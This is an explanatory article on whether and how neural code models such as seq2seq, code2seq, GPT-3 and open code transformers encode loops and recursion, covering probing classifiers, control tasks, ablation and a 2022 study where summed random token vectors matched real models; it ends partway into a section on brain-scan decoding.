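# How neural code models represent loops, recursion and other control flow

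## The question, the programs and the models

Code models are neural networks trained on source code. They complete half-written programs, summarise functions in English and predict what a program will print. They could hardly do any of this without some information about control flow, the order in which a program's statements run, as set by sequence, branches, loops and calls. Programmers write control flow explicitly, with keywords such as `for` and `if`, but the network has no labelled place for it. It has only its weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and the vectors it computes with them for each new program. Researchers want to know which of these numbers carry information about a loop or a recursive call, and whether the network's output depends on them.

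*Program Comprehension Does Not Primarily Rely On the Language Centers* (Srikant, Ivanova and colleagues, April 2023), a brain-imaging paper, states the question unusually directly. It is a rewrite, for computer scientists, of a study that the same group published in the journal *eLife* in 2020. The group scanned 24 people working on Python problems and 19 working on problems in ScratchJr, a visual programming system for children. Their main finding is that code consistently engages the brain's multiple demand system, a set of regions active in many kinds of hard mental task, but does not consistently engage the language system.

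Near the end, the paper suggests a use for machine learning. If researchers could isolate the "specific weights or layers that encode loops and recursion" in a model such as seq2seq, code2seq or GPT-3, and if the model's internal representations corresponded to patterns of brain activity, those weights or layers might help locate loops and recursion in the brain. The precedent was vision research, where other groups had matched the representations in image-recognition networks to those in the visual cortex.

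Srikant and colleagues suggested this as future work and ran no experiment on any of the three models. Their own scans could not have provided the brain data for a comparison on recursion, because the test programs contained loops, branches and plain sequences but no function calls. The proposal also assumes that there are specific weights or layers to isolate, which is an open question.

### Control flow in a short function

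The Python function below adds up the even numbers in a list. The line numbers are for reference only.

```
1  def sum_even(numbers):
2      total = 0
3      for n in numbers:
4          if n % 2 == 0:
5              total = total + n
6      return total
```

Given the list 3, 4, 8, the function returns 12. The lines of its body run in the order 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, 3, 4, 5, 3, 6. These five lines produce eleven steps, and a different list could produce a different sequence.

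A parser turns the text into an abstract syntax tree, which shows which constructs contain which. With the smaller expressions left out, the tree for this function looks like this:

```
FunctionDef  sum_even
    Assign   total = 0
    For      n in numbers
        If   n % 2 == 0
            Assign   total = total + n
    Return   total
```

The `If` node sits inside the `For` node because the test is part of the loop's body. The tree records the nesting and written order of statements. It has no edge back to the loop and doesn't show that line 4 may run a thousand times.

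The control-flow graph contains that information. Its nodes are statements, and an edge from one to another means that the second can run immediately after the first. Here line 2 leads to line 3, the loop header. Line 3 has two outgoing edges, one to line 4 if the list has another item and one to line 6 if it has run out. Line 4 leads to line 5 if the number is even and straight back to line 3 if it is odd. Line 5 also leads back to line 3. Without these edges back to line 3, the graph would describe a function that looks at one number at most.

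Control dependence is the relation between a statement and the condition or loop header that decides whether it runs. Line 5 depends on the test in line 4, and line 4 depends on the header in line 3. Line 6 depends on neither, because it runs whatever the list contains. The standard account comes from compiler research. *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization* (Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren, 1987) derives control dependences from the control-flow graph and combines them with data dependences, which link each operation to the operations whose results it needs. In tidy Python, control dependence often closely matches indentation, but the two can differ. If an early `return` is added inside the loop, line 6 depends on whether that `return` runs, although its indentation has not changed.

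### Recursion

A recursive function calls itself. The usual example is the factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to *n*.

```
1  def factorial(n):
2      if n == 0:
3          return 1
4      return n * factorial(n - 1)
```

Lines 2 and 3 are the base case, the input for which the function answers without another call. For any positive input, line 4 must compute the factorial of a smaller number before it can multiply. `factorial(3)` calls `factorial(2)`, which calls `factorial(1)`, which calls `factorial(0)`. Three calls are now pending, each with its own value of `n` and a multiplication still to do. The base case returns 1, and the pending calls then finish in reverse order, returning 1, 2 and 6.

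A loop could compute the same factorial by updating one running product, whereas recursion needs a stack of unfinished calls that grows with each call and shrinks with each return. The syntax tree of `factorial` contains no loop node and no keyword for recursion, only a call whose name matches that of the function around it. The control-flow graph of the function body has no cycle either, unless one adds an edge from the call back to the function's first line. Anyone searching a network for "loops and recursion" is therefore searching for two things that share few surface features.

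### Seq2seq: one token at a time

"Seq2seq", short for "sequence to sequence", is a neural network design. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, built an influential early version to translate English into French. Others later applied the design to code by treating a program as a sentence.

The input arrives as tokens, which are words, symbols or pieces of words. A recurrent network processes them in order and updates one vector as it goes. In the simplest form the update is

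$$h_t = \mathrm{sigm}(W^{hx}x_t + W^{hh}h_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the vector for the current token, $h_{t-1}$ is the result of the previous step, the two $W$ matrices are learned weights, and sigm squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector $h_t$ is the hidden state. In general, a hidden state is the vector that a network holds for a token or a whole program at a given layer or time step. A neuron is one coordinate of such a vector. Sutskever and colleagues used a more elaborate recurrent unit, the long short-term memory or LSTM, which has learned gates that control how much of the old content stays and how much new content enters. In an LSTM, a neuron goes by the name of cell.

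The full design uses two LSTMs. The encoder processes the input, and its final state becomes a summary vector $v$. The decoder starts from $v$ and produces the output one token at a time, conditioning each one on $v$ and the tokens already produced. In the 2014 network, each LSTM had four layers of 1,000 cells, and 8,000 numbers represented the whole sentence.

When the encoder reads `sum_even`, anything it retains about the word `for` must survive about seventeen more updates before the encoder reaches `return`. *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (2023), a survey, calls the single summary vector a bottleneck for long inputs and describes the basic design as weak on the long-range dependencies common in code. Sutskever and colleagues had reported no such trouble with long sentences, but only after they reversed the order of the source words, which raised their translation score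 from 25.9 to 30.6. Later versions eased the bottleneck with attention, which gives the decoder a weighted average of all the encoder's hidden states at each step.

### Code2seq: paths through the syntax tree

Alon, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *code2seq*, kept the encoder and decoder but changed the input. Their network does not process the program as a line of tokens. It works in five steps:

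1. A parser builds the abstract syntax tree, and the system samples pairs of leaves at random, 200 pairs per program in the final version. The leaves hold names and values such as `total` or `0`.
2. Each pair defines one path through the tree. In `sum_even`, a path from `numbers` in line 3 to `total` in line 5 runs through the nodes `For`, `If` and `Assign`.
3. An LSTM processes the nodes of each path in both directions. A further layer combines the result with vectors for the two names at the ends, which gives one vector $z_i$ per path.
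4. The average of all the path vectors becomes the decoder's starting state.
5. The decoder, another LSTM, produces the output word by word, with attention over the path vectors at each step.

The main task was to predict a Java method's name from its body. On the largest of three datasets, code2seq had an F1 score of 59.2, a measure that penalizes both wrong and missing words. A token-based LSTM with attention scored 55.2 and a transformer scored 48.1, although both had several times as many weights as code2seq.

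Two features of code2seq matter when looking for loops inside the network. First, the loop is already in the input as a `For` node with its own learned vector, so the network doesn't have to work out from the text that a loop is present. Alon and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two Java methods that count a character in a string, one with a `for` loop and one with a do-while loop. Their token sequences look different, but some of their syntax paths are identical except for the loop node. Second, the network treats the program as an unordered set of paths. The recurrence runs along each path through the tree, not through the program from top to bottom or in order of execution, so no hidden state represents the program up to a given line.

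### GPT-3: a transformer

GPT-3 is a transformer, a different kind of model that uses no recurrence. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced this architecture in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer processes all the tokens of an input in parallel through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, and each token has its own hidden state at every layer.

Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes three vectors per token, a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the others, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds up the values in those proportions:

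$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the vectors for all tokens, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. In `sum_even`, a head could carry information from `for` to `return` in one step instead of through seventeen successive updates.

The feed-forward layer, often called the MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. It expands the vector, sets negative values to zero (or applies a similar function) and compresses the result. The coordinates of the expanded vector are also called neurons, and in work on transformers the word usually means these coordinates.

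GPT-style models add a mask that blocks attention to later tokens, and they are trained to predict the next token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion weights in 96 layers, with 96 attention heads per layer and hidden states of 12,288 numbers.

Srikant and colleagues list GPT-3, a transformer, as a recurrent model, which is accurate only in a loose sense. Each token GPT-3 generates is added to the input for the next step, but no single state passes from token to token inside the network as it does in an LSTM. Each token goes through the same fixed number of layers, which limits how deep a recursion the network can follow in a single pass. The mistake matters in practice because someone looking for "the weights that encode loops" would need to examine cells that change over time in an LSTM, but attention heads and feed-forward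 neurons at particular layers in a transformer. Loops in code are also different from "looped transformers", which are networks that apply their own layers repeatedly to the same input.

GPT-3 is only marginally a code model. Its training data came from web pages, books and Wikipedia, with no dedicated collection of programs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, noted that it could still write simple Python functions, but it solved none of their 164 test problems. Codex, a GPT model that they trained further on code from GitHub, solved 28.8 percent on the first attempt.

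### Which models outsiders can open

A researcher needs access to a model's weights to isolate a single weight or layer. Alon and colleagues published their code, data and trained models. A basic seq2seq network is small enough by current standards for a research group to train its own.

Nobody outside OpenAI can carry out the 2023 proposal on GPT-3, the model it names, because the model is closed. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company released no language model with open weights between GPT-2 and August 2025. OpenAI's announcement, *Open weights and AI for all*, lists Whisper, GPT-2 and CLIP as earlier open releases and does not mention GPT-3. Outsiders could once send text to GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid interface, but it gave no access to hidden states. Access to the original models ended on January 4, 2024, under a schedule in OpenAI's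 *GPT-4 API general availability*.

Open transformers have to stand in for it. *CodeBERT* (2020) describes an early one, trained on code in six programming languages and English documentation. Meta AI's *Code Llama* (2023) comes in four sizes, from 7 to 70 billion weights, under a licence that allows research and commercial use. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The table compares three of these models with GPT-3. Each total is the number of layers multiplied by the number of heads or feed-forward neurons per layer.

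| Model | Layers | Hidden state size | Attention heads, total | Feed-forward neurons, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 24 | 896 | 336 | 116,736 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 28 | 3,584 | 784 | 530,432 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 64 | 5,120 | 2,560 | 1,769,472 |
| GPT-3 175B | 96 | 12,288 | 9,216 | 4,718,592 |

The stand-ins differ in how much of the code a hidden state can reflect. Code Llama and Qwen2.5-Coder are GPT-style models, so the hidden state at the word `for` can reflect only that word and what came before it. CodeBERT also uses the tokens that come after, so its hidden state at `for` can contain information about the loop's body. A result about that token in CodeBERT may therefore not carry over to GPT-3 or any other left-to-right model.

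## What it would mean for a model to encode a loop

A claim that a code model "encodes loops" can mean that its hidden states represent the word `for`, which lines the loop repeats, or how many times it has repeated them. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. The four Python fragments below help distinguish them. Each adds the numbers from 1 to 3 and leaves 6 in `total` (`range(1, 4)` stops before 4).

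```
# for loop
total = 0
for i in range(1, 4):
    total = total + i

# while loop
total = 0
i = 1
while i <= 3:
    total = total + i
    i = i + 1

# unrolled statements
total = 0
total = total + 1
total = total + 2
total = total + 3

# recursive function
def sum_to(n):
    if n == 0:
        return 0
    return n + sum_to(n - 1)

total = sum_to(3)
```

A model might encode information about these programs at five levels:

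- (a) Keyword: the program contains `for` or `while`.
- (b) Extent and nesting: where the loop's body begins and ends, and how many other constructs enclose it.
- (c) Graph relations: the edges of the control-flow graph, including the one from the body back to the header.
- (d) Run-time state: which iteration the program has reached, and what values its variables have.
- (e) Recursion: the function's call to itself, the base case, and the calls still pending.

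| Level | For loop | While loop | Unrolled | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Keyword | `for` | `while` | none | none that marks repetition |
| (b) Extent and nesting | one-line body | two-line body | no body | function body with a branch inside |
| (c) Graph relations | edge back to header | edge back to header | straight line | no cycle without an added call edge |
| (d) Run-time state | `i` is 1, 2, 3; `total` is 0, 1, 3, 6 | `i` is 1, 2, 3, 4; `total` is 0, 1, 3, 6 | `total` is 0, 1, 3, 6 | `n` is 3, 2, 1, 0; calls return 0, 1, 3, 6 |
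| (e) Recursion | absent | absent | absent | self-call, base case, up to three pending additions |

The numbers 0, 1, 3 and 6 appear in every column of row (d). A model can therefore track `total` correctly without representing a loop, as it would have to in the unrolled program. Evidence that the model represents the loop has to come from something the unrolled program lacks, such as the iteration number.

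Level (a) can also hold without much of level (b). In *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) compared the lines `if var1:` and `if var1 == var2:`. In the syntax tree, `var1` is two steps from `if` in the first line and three steps away in the second. They concluded that the hidden states of the code models they examined, which had up to 3.7 billion weights, did not contain enough information to distinguish such subtle differences in syntax.

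Karmakar and Robbes (2023), in *INSPECT*, similarly distinguish surface, syntactic, structural and semantic properties of code. They also warn that a model may learn that a program's length correlates with its complexity without representing complexity itself. The same could happen with loops, if programs that contain them tend to be longer.

### Hard cases

Programs that have one level without another make good tests. The comment above the first fragment contains the word `for`, but it isn't executed. A detector that responds to it has only found a word, which is less than level (a) requires. Many test sets can't reveal this mistake. Anand and colleagues, for example, removed all comments from their 3,000 Python programs.

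A loop that runs zero times shows the difference between a program's structure and its execution. Changing `range(1, 4)` to `range(1, 1)` alters one character. The keyword, body and control-flow graph stay the same, but the body never runs and `total` stays at 0. A model that answers 6 has at most the first three levels.

Recursion can also come very close to a loop, as in this version of `sum_to`:

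```
def sum_to(n, total=0):
    if n == 0:
        return total
    return sum_to(n - 1, total + n)
```

This function is tail-recursive, meaning the call to itself is the last thing it does. Its arguments run through (3, 0), (2, 3), (1, 5) and (0, 6), the same values that a loop counting down from 3 would produce. No addition is left to do after a call returns. Some languages, such as Scheme, run such a function as a loop, while Python still keeps a record of every call. The function has the self-call and the base case at level (e), but a model could follow the computation without a stack.

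Finally, suppose the last line of the original `sum_to` called `sum_two(n - 1)`, a different function. The text would hardly change, but the function would no longer be recursive. A model that matches names loosely would still label it recursive. A model could also miss the recursion in two functions that call each other, because neither calls itself directly.

### Decodable, usable and used

At each of the five levels, there is also the question of what the model does with the information. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that researchers often write of "readability" or "usability" without defining the terms. Here, information is decodable if a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states, can read it. It is usable if the model's own later layers could read it with their existing weights. It is used if the model's output depends on it.

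All three are needed because "containing information" is too weak a standard for programs. The text of the first fragment fully determines that its loop runs three times, so in the strict mathematical sense the input tokens already contain that number before the network has computed anything. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) deals with this by measuring information relative to a limited reader:

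$$U_R = H_R(\text{fact}) - H_R(\text{fact} \mid \text{input})$$

Here $R$ is the set of predictors the reader may use, and $U_R$ is the information that this reader can use. The first term is the best predictor's uncertainty about the fact without any input, and the second is its uncertainty with the input. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of encryption, which makes a text's information unusable to a limited reader until it is decrypted. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that processing creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use. A layer would do this if it computed the number of iterations and wrote the result along one direction of the hidden state. $R$ is a set of probes when we ask whether a fact is decodable, and whatever the later layers can compute when we ask whether it is usable.

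A probe can decode information that the model cannot use. Suppose a GPT-style model has to give the final value of `total` after processing the first fragment. At the colon after `range(1, 4)`, a probe might decode the number of iterations, three, from the last layer's hidden state. The model uses that hidden state only to predict the next token, a line break. No attention head comes after the last layer, so none can carry the number from that state to the end of the program, where the model gives its answer.

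The number can also be usable without being used, because whether a model uses it always depends on the task. Later layers might use the number from an earlier layer when the model is asked what the program prints. If the model is instead asked for a good name for the program, its answer may not depend on the number.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can decode information from a network even when that information is no help with the network's task. They trained recurrent networks to judge whether one English sentence follows from another. In one training set every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe of the network trained on this set still identified the tense of new sentences 82.8 percent of the time, compared with 82.9 percent for a network trained on an equally large set with mixed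 tenses. Chance was 50 percent. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, both figures fell to about 63 percent, which is still above chance.

In a second experiment, the networks compared the first letters of two strings. Ravichander and colleagues inserted an irrelevant letter *c* into half of the strings at random, and a probe could still detect the *c* well above chance. By the same logic, a model trained to name functions might retain whether a loop used `for` or `while` even if the name never depends on it.

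Testing whether a model uses a property requires changing its hidden state and observing the output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this for grammatical properties in a language model and found that high probe accuracy did not mean the model used the property. Belinkov contrasts this with a 2018 experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, in which adjusting hidden states using a probe improved a model's handling of singular and plural verbs. The results may conflict partly because the methods were crude. In two of the three cases that *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) examined, random deletions did more damage than the original removal method, and newer methods avoided that problem.

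Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The first condition is close to saying that the information is decodable, the second that it is usable, and the last two that it is used. In his example, a map of Toronto carries information about both the streets and the ink at the factory that printed it, but it represents only the streets, because its owner uses only the information about them to get around.

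Yetman disagrees with an earlier account by Harding (2023) on two points that matter for loops. Harding ties representation to a particular task, whereas Yetman wants it to explain behaviour across many tasks. On his view, an iteration count that only helps a model predict one kind of printout would be a weak case of representation. Harding also requires that a state be able to misrepresent. Yetman drops this condition because a largely inaccurate map can still serve a driver who needs only the accurate parts. Misrepresentation is still useful as a test, though. If a probe decodes "iteration 2" when the program has reached iteration 3, and the model then gives the total for iteration 2, the matching errors suggest that the model relies on the probed state, although this is still a correlation.

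### Localised and distributed encodings

Looking for "specific weights or layers" for loops assumes that a small part of the network processes them. Two tests make this assumption precise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) calls a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Researchers test necessity by ablation, which removes a component, and sufficiency by activation patching, which copies the component's activation into a run that lacks the information. They can also apply both tests to a probe by giving it only the chosen neurons or all the others.

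An encoding is localised if a small set of neurons, heads or layers is both sufficient and necessary for the information, and distributed if the information is spread over many units, so that no small set is necessary. Necessity alone is weak evidence of localisation, because deleting the vectors that represent the input tokens would ruin every answer about a loop, but only because the rest of the network depends on them.

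What counts as "small" also depends on whether we count layers or neurons. The smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model has 24 layers, each with 4,864 feed-forward neurons, so an encoding can be localised to one layer and still be distributed across many neurons within it.

### The choice of axes

Whether an encoding is localised to neurons also depends on the axes used to describe the hidden state. Let $z$ be +1 for a token inside a loop body and −1 for a token outside one, with both equally common. Suppose that a hidden state has 100 coordinates. The first equals $z$ and the other 99 are independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1:

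$$h = (z, \varepsilon_2, \ldots, \varepsilon_{100})$$

The first neuron is sufficient because it gives $z$ exactly, and necessary because the others contain no information about the loop. If we rotate all the vectors with a matrix $Q$ that turns the first axis into the direction $u = (0.1, 0.1, \ldots, 0.1)$, every coordinate of the new vector $h' = Qh$ equals $0.1z$ plus noise. Any single neuron now predicts $z$ correctly only 54 percent of the time. Without any one neuron, the remaining 99 still predict $z$ almost perfectly, and without any 50, the rest are right 84 percent of the time. The encoding is now distributed by the definitions above.

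A linear probe can't tell the difference. It multiplies the hidden state by a list of weights $w$, and for every such list the rotated weights $Qw$ give the same result on the rotated vectors:

$$(Qw)^{T}(Qh) = w^{T}Q^{T}Qh = w^{T}h$$

The best unregularised probe is therefore equally accurate on both versions. Penalising the squared weights makes no difference either, because rotation preserves length. But penalising the absolute weights favours the first version, where the ideal weights add up to 1 instead of 10.

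Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, randomly rotated the 256 units of one layer in the image classifier AlexNet. The number of distinct visual concepts, such as lamps or wheels, that matched at least one unit fell by 80 percent. The layer remained exactly as good for classification, because the next step could undo the rotation.

The large drop also shows that the original axes were not arbitrary in that network. An earlier paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), had reported that random directions looked just as meaningful as single units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains when to expect meaningful axes. Applying a function to each coordinate separately, such as setting negative values to zero, breaks the symmetry between directions. This encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. *On Privileged and Convergent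 Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) notes that in a simple two-layer network without such a function, a single neuron could represent any feature while the output stayed the same.

It therefore makes more sense to look for "loop neurons" among a transformer's feed-forward neurons or an LSTM's cells, which go through such functions, than among the coordinates of the hidden states that pass between transformer layers. Claims about whole layers don't depend on the choice of axes, because a rotation mixes the coordinates within a layer and moves nothing to another layer. If layer 12 carries the information and layer 11 does not, that remains true after any rotation.

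### Redundant copies

Ablation can miss a localised encoding. Suppose two neurons each have the value 1 inside a loop body and 0 outside, and a later unit responds if at least one of them is at 1. Setting either neuron alone to 0 changes nothing, because the other still triggers the unit. A researcher who ablates one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though the unit's response depends entirely on the pair.

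Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares this to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have broken without either rock, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. One remedy is to ablate sets of neurons together, but even the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model has about 6.8 billion pairs of feed-forward neurons to test. Mueller also recommends switching a neuron on where it would normally be off. In the example, setting either neuron to 1 outside a loop triggers the later unit, which reveals that neuron's role.

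Exact redundancy of this kind may be uncommon. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that the effects of several components usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. Backups that activate only after damage are better documented. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another compensated.

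Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation for such apparent repairs. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the verdict, as measured by giving them the values they would have had for the opposite statement. Of 81 later units, 52 counteracted the signal from these neurons in proportion to its strength, even in the intact model. An ablation that weakens the signal also weakens this counteraction, so the output changes less than the neurons' own contribution would suggest. Ablation can therefore understate what a neuron does even when nothing else in the network duplicates its function.

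## Probing classifiers and the keyword problem

Researchers usually start looking for loops inside a code model by training a probe on its hidden states. Probes take little compute and leave the model unchanged, but a successful one shows only that the information can be decoded. A program with a loop nearly always contains the word `for` or `while`, so a probe can identify such programs perfectly without any information about what the loop does.

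### How a linear probe works

Suppose we want to know whether a hidden state indicates that its token is inside a loop body. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the model, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on a collection of programs and save the hidden state $h$ of every token at one layer. A parser supplies the correct label for each token, "inside" or "outside".
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from $h$.
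4. Test the classifier on programs that were not in its training set.
5. Repeat with a new classifier at every other layer and compare the results.

In a linear probe, the classifier is

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Each row of $W$ contains the weights for one label. Multiplying $W$ by $h$ and adding $b$ gives one score per label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. For the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model, whose hidden states have 896 coordinates, a probe with two labels has 1,794 adjustable numbers.

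Some labels, such as "contains a loop", describe a whole program. A probe for these labels needs one vector per program, which researchers usually get by averaging the hidden states of all the tokens or taking the hidden state of the last token. The test set should consist of whole programs, because if tokens from one program appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can do well by recognising the program.

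### Control tasks and selectivity

A high score can mean that the hidden states separate the labels clearly, or that the probe is powerful enough to learn the task from almost any input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed control tasks to distinguish these cases. A control task keeps the inputs and the label set but assigns each distinct word a random label, which the word keeps wherever it appears. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

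In `sum_even`, the function from the first section that adds up even numbers, `total` appears four times. Its true labels are outside, inside, inside and outside the loop body. For the control task, we toss a coin once for each distinct token, so `total` might be labelled "inside" all four times. If a linear probe labels 95 of 100 test tokens correctly on the real task and 70 on the control task, its selectivity is the difference, 25 points. If a larger probe labels 96 and 92 correctly, its selectivity is only 4 points. The extra correct token on the real task is weak evidence about the model, because the larger probe can memorise nearly any labelling of the vocabulary.

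Hewitt and Liang got similar results when they probed ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, for 45 part-of-speech tags such as noun and verb.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut. Even on an untrained recurrent network running on ELMo's word vectors, the probe was 96.3 percent accurate, with a selectivity of 20.6.

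The method is still used. Barez and colleagues include it in their 2026 survey, and *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) assigns each word a random tag to check whether its probes rely on memorised words.

### Linear or non-linear probes

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Some favor linear probes because they can find only information that is already in an accessible form, and because Hewitt and Liang found them the most selective. But a model may encode a property non-linearly, which a linear probe can miss. For example, if one neuron is at 1 only inside loops and another is at 1 only inside branches, no linear probe on these two neurons can identify the tokens inside exactly one of the two constructs, although a small non-linear probe can.

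Hewitt and Liang's data contain some evidence for this objection. In a second task, the probe had to link each word to the word it depends on grammatically. When both kinds of probe were tuned for selectivity, a probe with two hidden layers reached 92.8 percent accuracy and a bilinear probe, the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 91.0 percent. They concluded that a bilinear function could not extract some of the information about syntax trees. This matters for code because nesting is also a relation in a tree.

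Others object to the control tasks themselves. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but has one fixed label in the control task. The best strategy is therefore pure memorisation, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy fell substantially for all three probing methods it tried when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. Control accuracy must then depend on the hidden states as well as the probe, and low selectivity may partly mean that the model preserves word identity well. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This penalises a probe that needs a lot of training data or a complicated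 rule to reach the same accuracy.

None of these positions solves the keyword problem, because even a simple, highly selective probe can depend on a single word if that word determines the label.

### A perfect score without a model

An experiment that preceded the 2023 proposal by Srikant and colleagues illustrates this problem. *Convergent Representations of Computer Programs in Human and Artificial Neural Networks* (Srikant, Lipkin and colleagues, 2022) compared code models with brain scans of programmers and also probed the models directly.

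The programs were 3 to 10 lines of Python. The control-flow probe had to classify each program as having a `for` loop, an `if`, or neither. No program contained both. Another probe predicted the number of steps each program took to run.

The group tested six neural models. One was a seq2seq model that used a GRU, a recurrent unit similar to an LSTM but simpler, and the other five were transformers. They also tested two simple counting methods. A bag-of-words vector lists how often each token occurs in the program, and TF-IDF gives rarer tokens more weight. They included a baseline with no trained weights, called Token Projection. It assigns each token in the vocabulary a vector of 128 random numbers and adds up the vectors of all the tokens in a program.

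| Source of the program's vector | Control flow (accuracy) | Run-time steps (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq (GRU) | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| CodeBERT | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| CodeBERTa | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| CodeTransformer | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| CodeGPT | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| XLNet | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Bag-of-words | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| TF-IDF | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Sum of random token vectors | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Baseline with shuffled labels | 0.31 | 0.00 |

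Every model did very well compared with the shuffled labels, but four of the six neural models scored lower than the sum of random vectors, which identified control flow perfectly.

A little linear algebra explains why. Let $c_t$ be the number of times token $t$ occurs in a program and $r_t$ its random vector. The program's vector is

$$s = \sum_t c_t r_t = Rc$$

where $R$ has 128 rows and one column for each distinct token. If there are no more than 128 distinct tokens, the columns are linearly independent with probability 1, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. The matrix $R^TR$ then has an inverse, and the counts follow exactly:

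$$c = (R^TR)^{-1}R^Ts$$

The row of $(R^TR)^{-1}R^T$ that belongs to `for` has 128 weights. The dot product of these weights with $s$ is the number of times `for` occurs, and a linear probe can learn this calculation.

In a two-dimensional example, let `for` be (2, 1) and `=` be (1, 3). A program with one `for` and two `=` signs has the summed vector (4, 7). The weights (0.6, −0.2) give 0.6 × 4 − 0.2 × 7 = 1, the correct count for `for`. Adding more `=` signs doesn't change the result, because each one adds 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.

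The probe can then classify the programs by scoring "loop" as 10 times the count of `for`, "branch" as 10 times the count of `if`, and "neither" as a constant 5. A program with one `for` and no `if` gets scores of 10, 0 and 5, so the probe correctly labels it "loop".

The programs in the study probably stayed below the limit of 128 distinct tokens, because they were short and the tokenizer for this baseline used one token for all numbers and one for all strings. Above the limit, a probe cannot recover every count exactly, but it could still estimate the count of a single keyword quite well, because random vectors with 128 coordinates are nearly perpendicular.

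Addition ignores order, so a scrambled program has the same vector as the original, with no information about where a loop's body ends or which statement runs next. Since all numbers share one token, `range(3)` and `range(300)` also give the same vector. A perfect score on this test therefore requires only level (a), the presence of a keyword. CodeBERT and the seq2seq model may well represent more than that, but we can't tell from these programs. For the same reason, XLNet's lower score doesn't show that it represents loops worse than random vectors do. Its layers may have made token counts harder for a linear probe to extract.

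Srikant and colleagues wrote that the near-perfect accuracy was expected, because certain tokens separate the classes completely. They also wrote that the models "faithfully encode" the properties, a claim that is justified only if "encode" means that a probe can decode them.

A control task would not have exposed the problem. If each program had a random label, no probe could predict the labels of new programs better than chance, about one in three. The sum of random vectors would therefore have a selectivity of about 67 points, as high as any real model's.

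The group also reported that the number of run-time steps had a correlation of 0.90 with whether the program contained a loop. A predictor that gave one value for programs with `for` and another for the rest would thus reach about 0.90, the same as the best neural model in the table. The results for run-time steps are therefore not clear evidence of level (d), information about a program's execution. Testing for that information would require many loops that differ only in how often they repeat.

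### The same programs in the brain

The main purpose of the 2022 study was to decode the same properties from people's brain activity. Srikant and colleagues reused scans of 24 participants from the 2020 *eLife* study *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*. Each participant saw 48 programs and 24 English descriptions of programs, worked out each result mentally, and chose an answer from four options. The scanner recorded blood flow, an indirect measure of brain activity, in small volumes called voxels.

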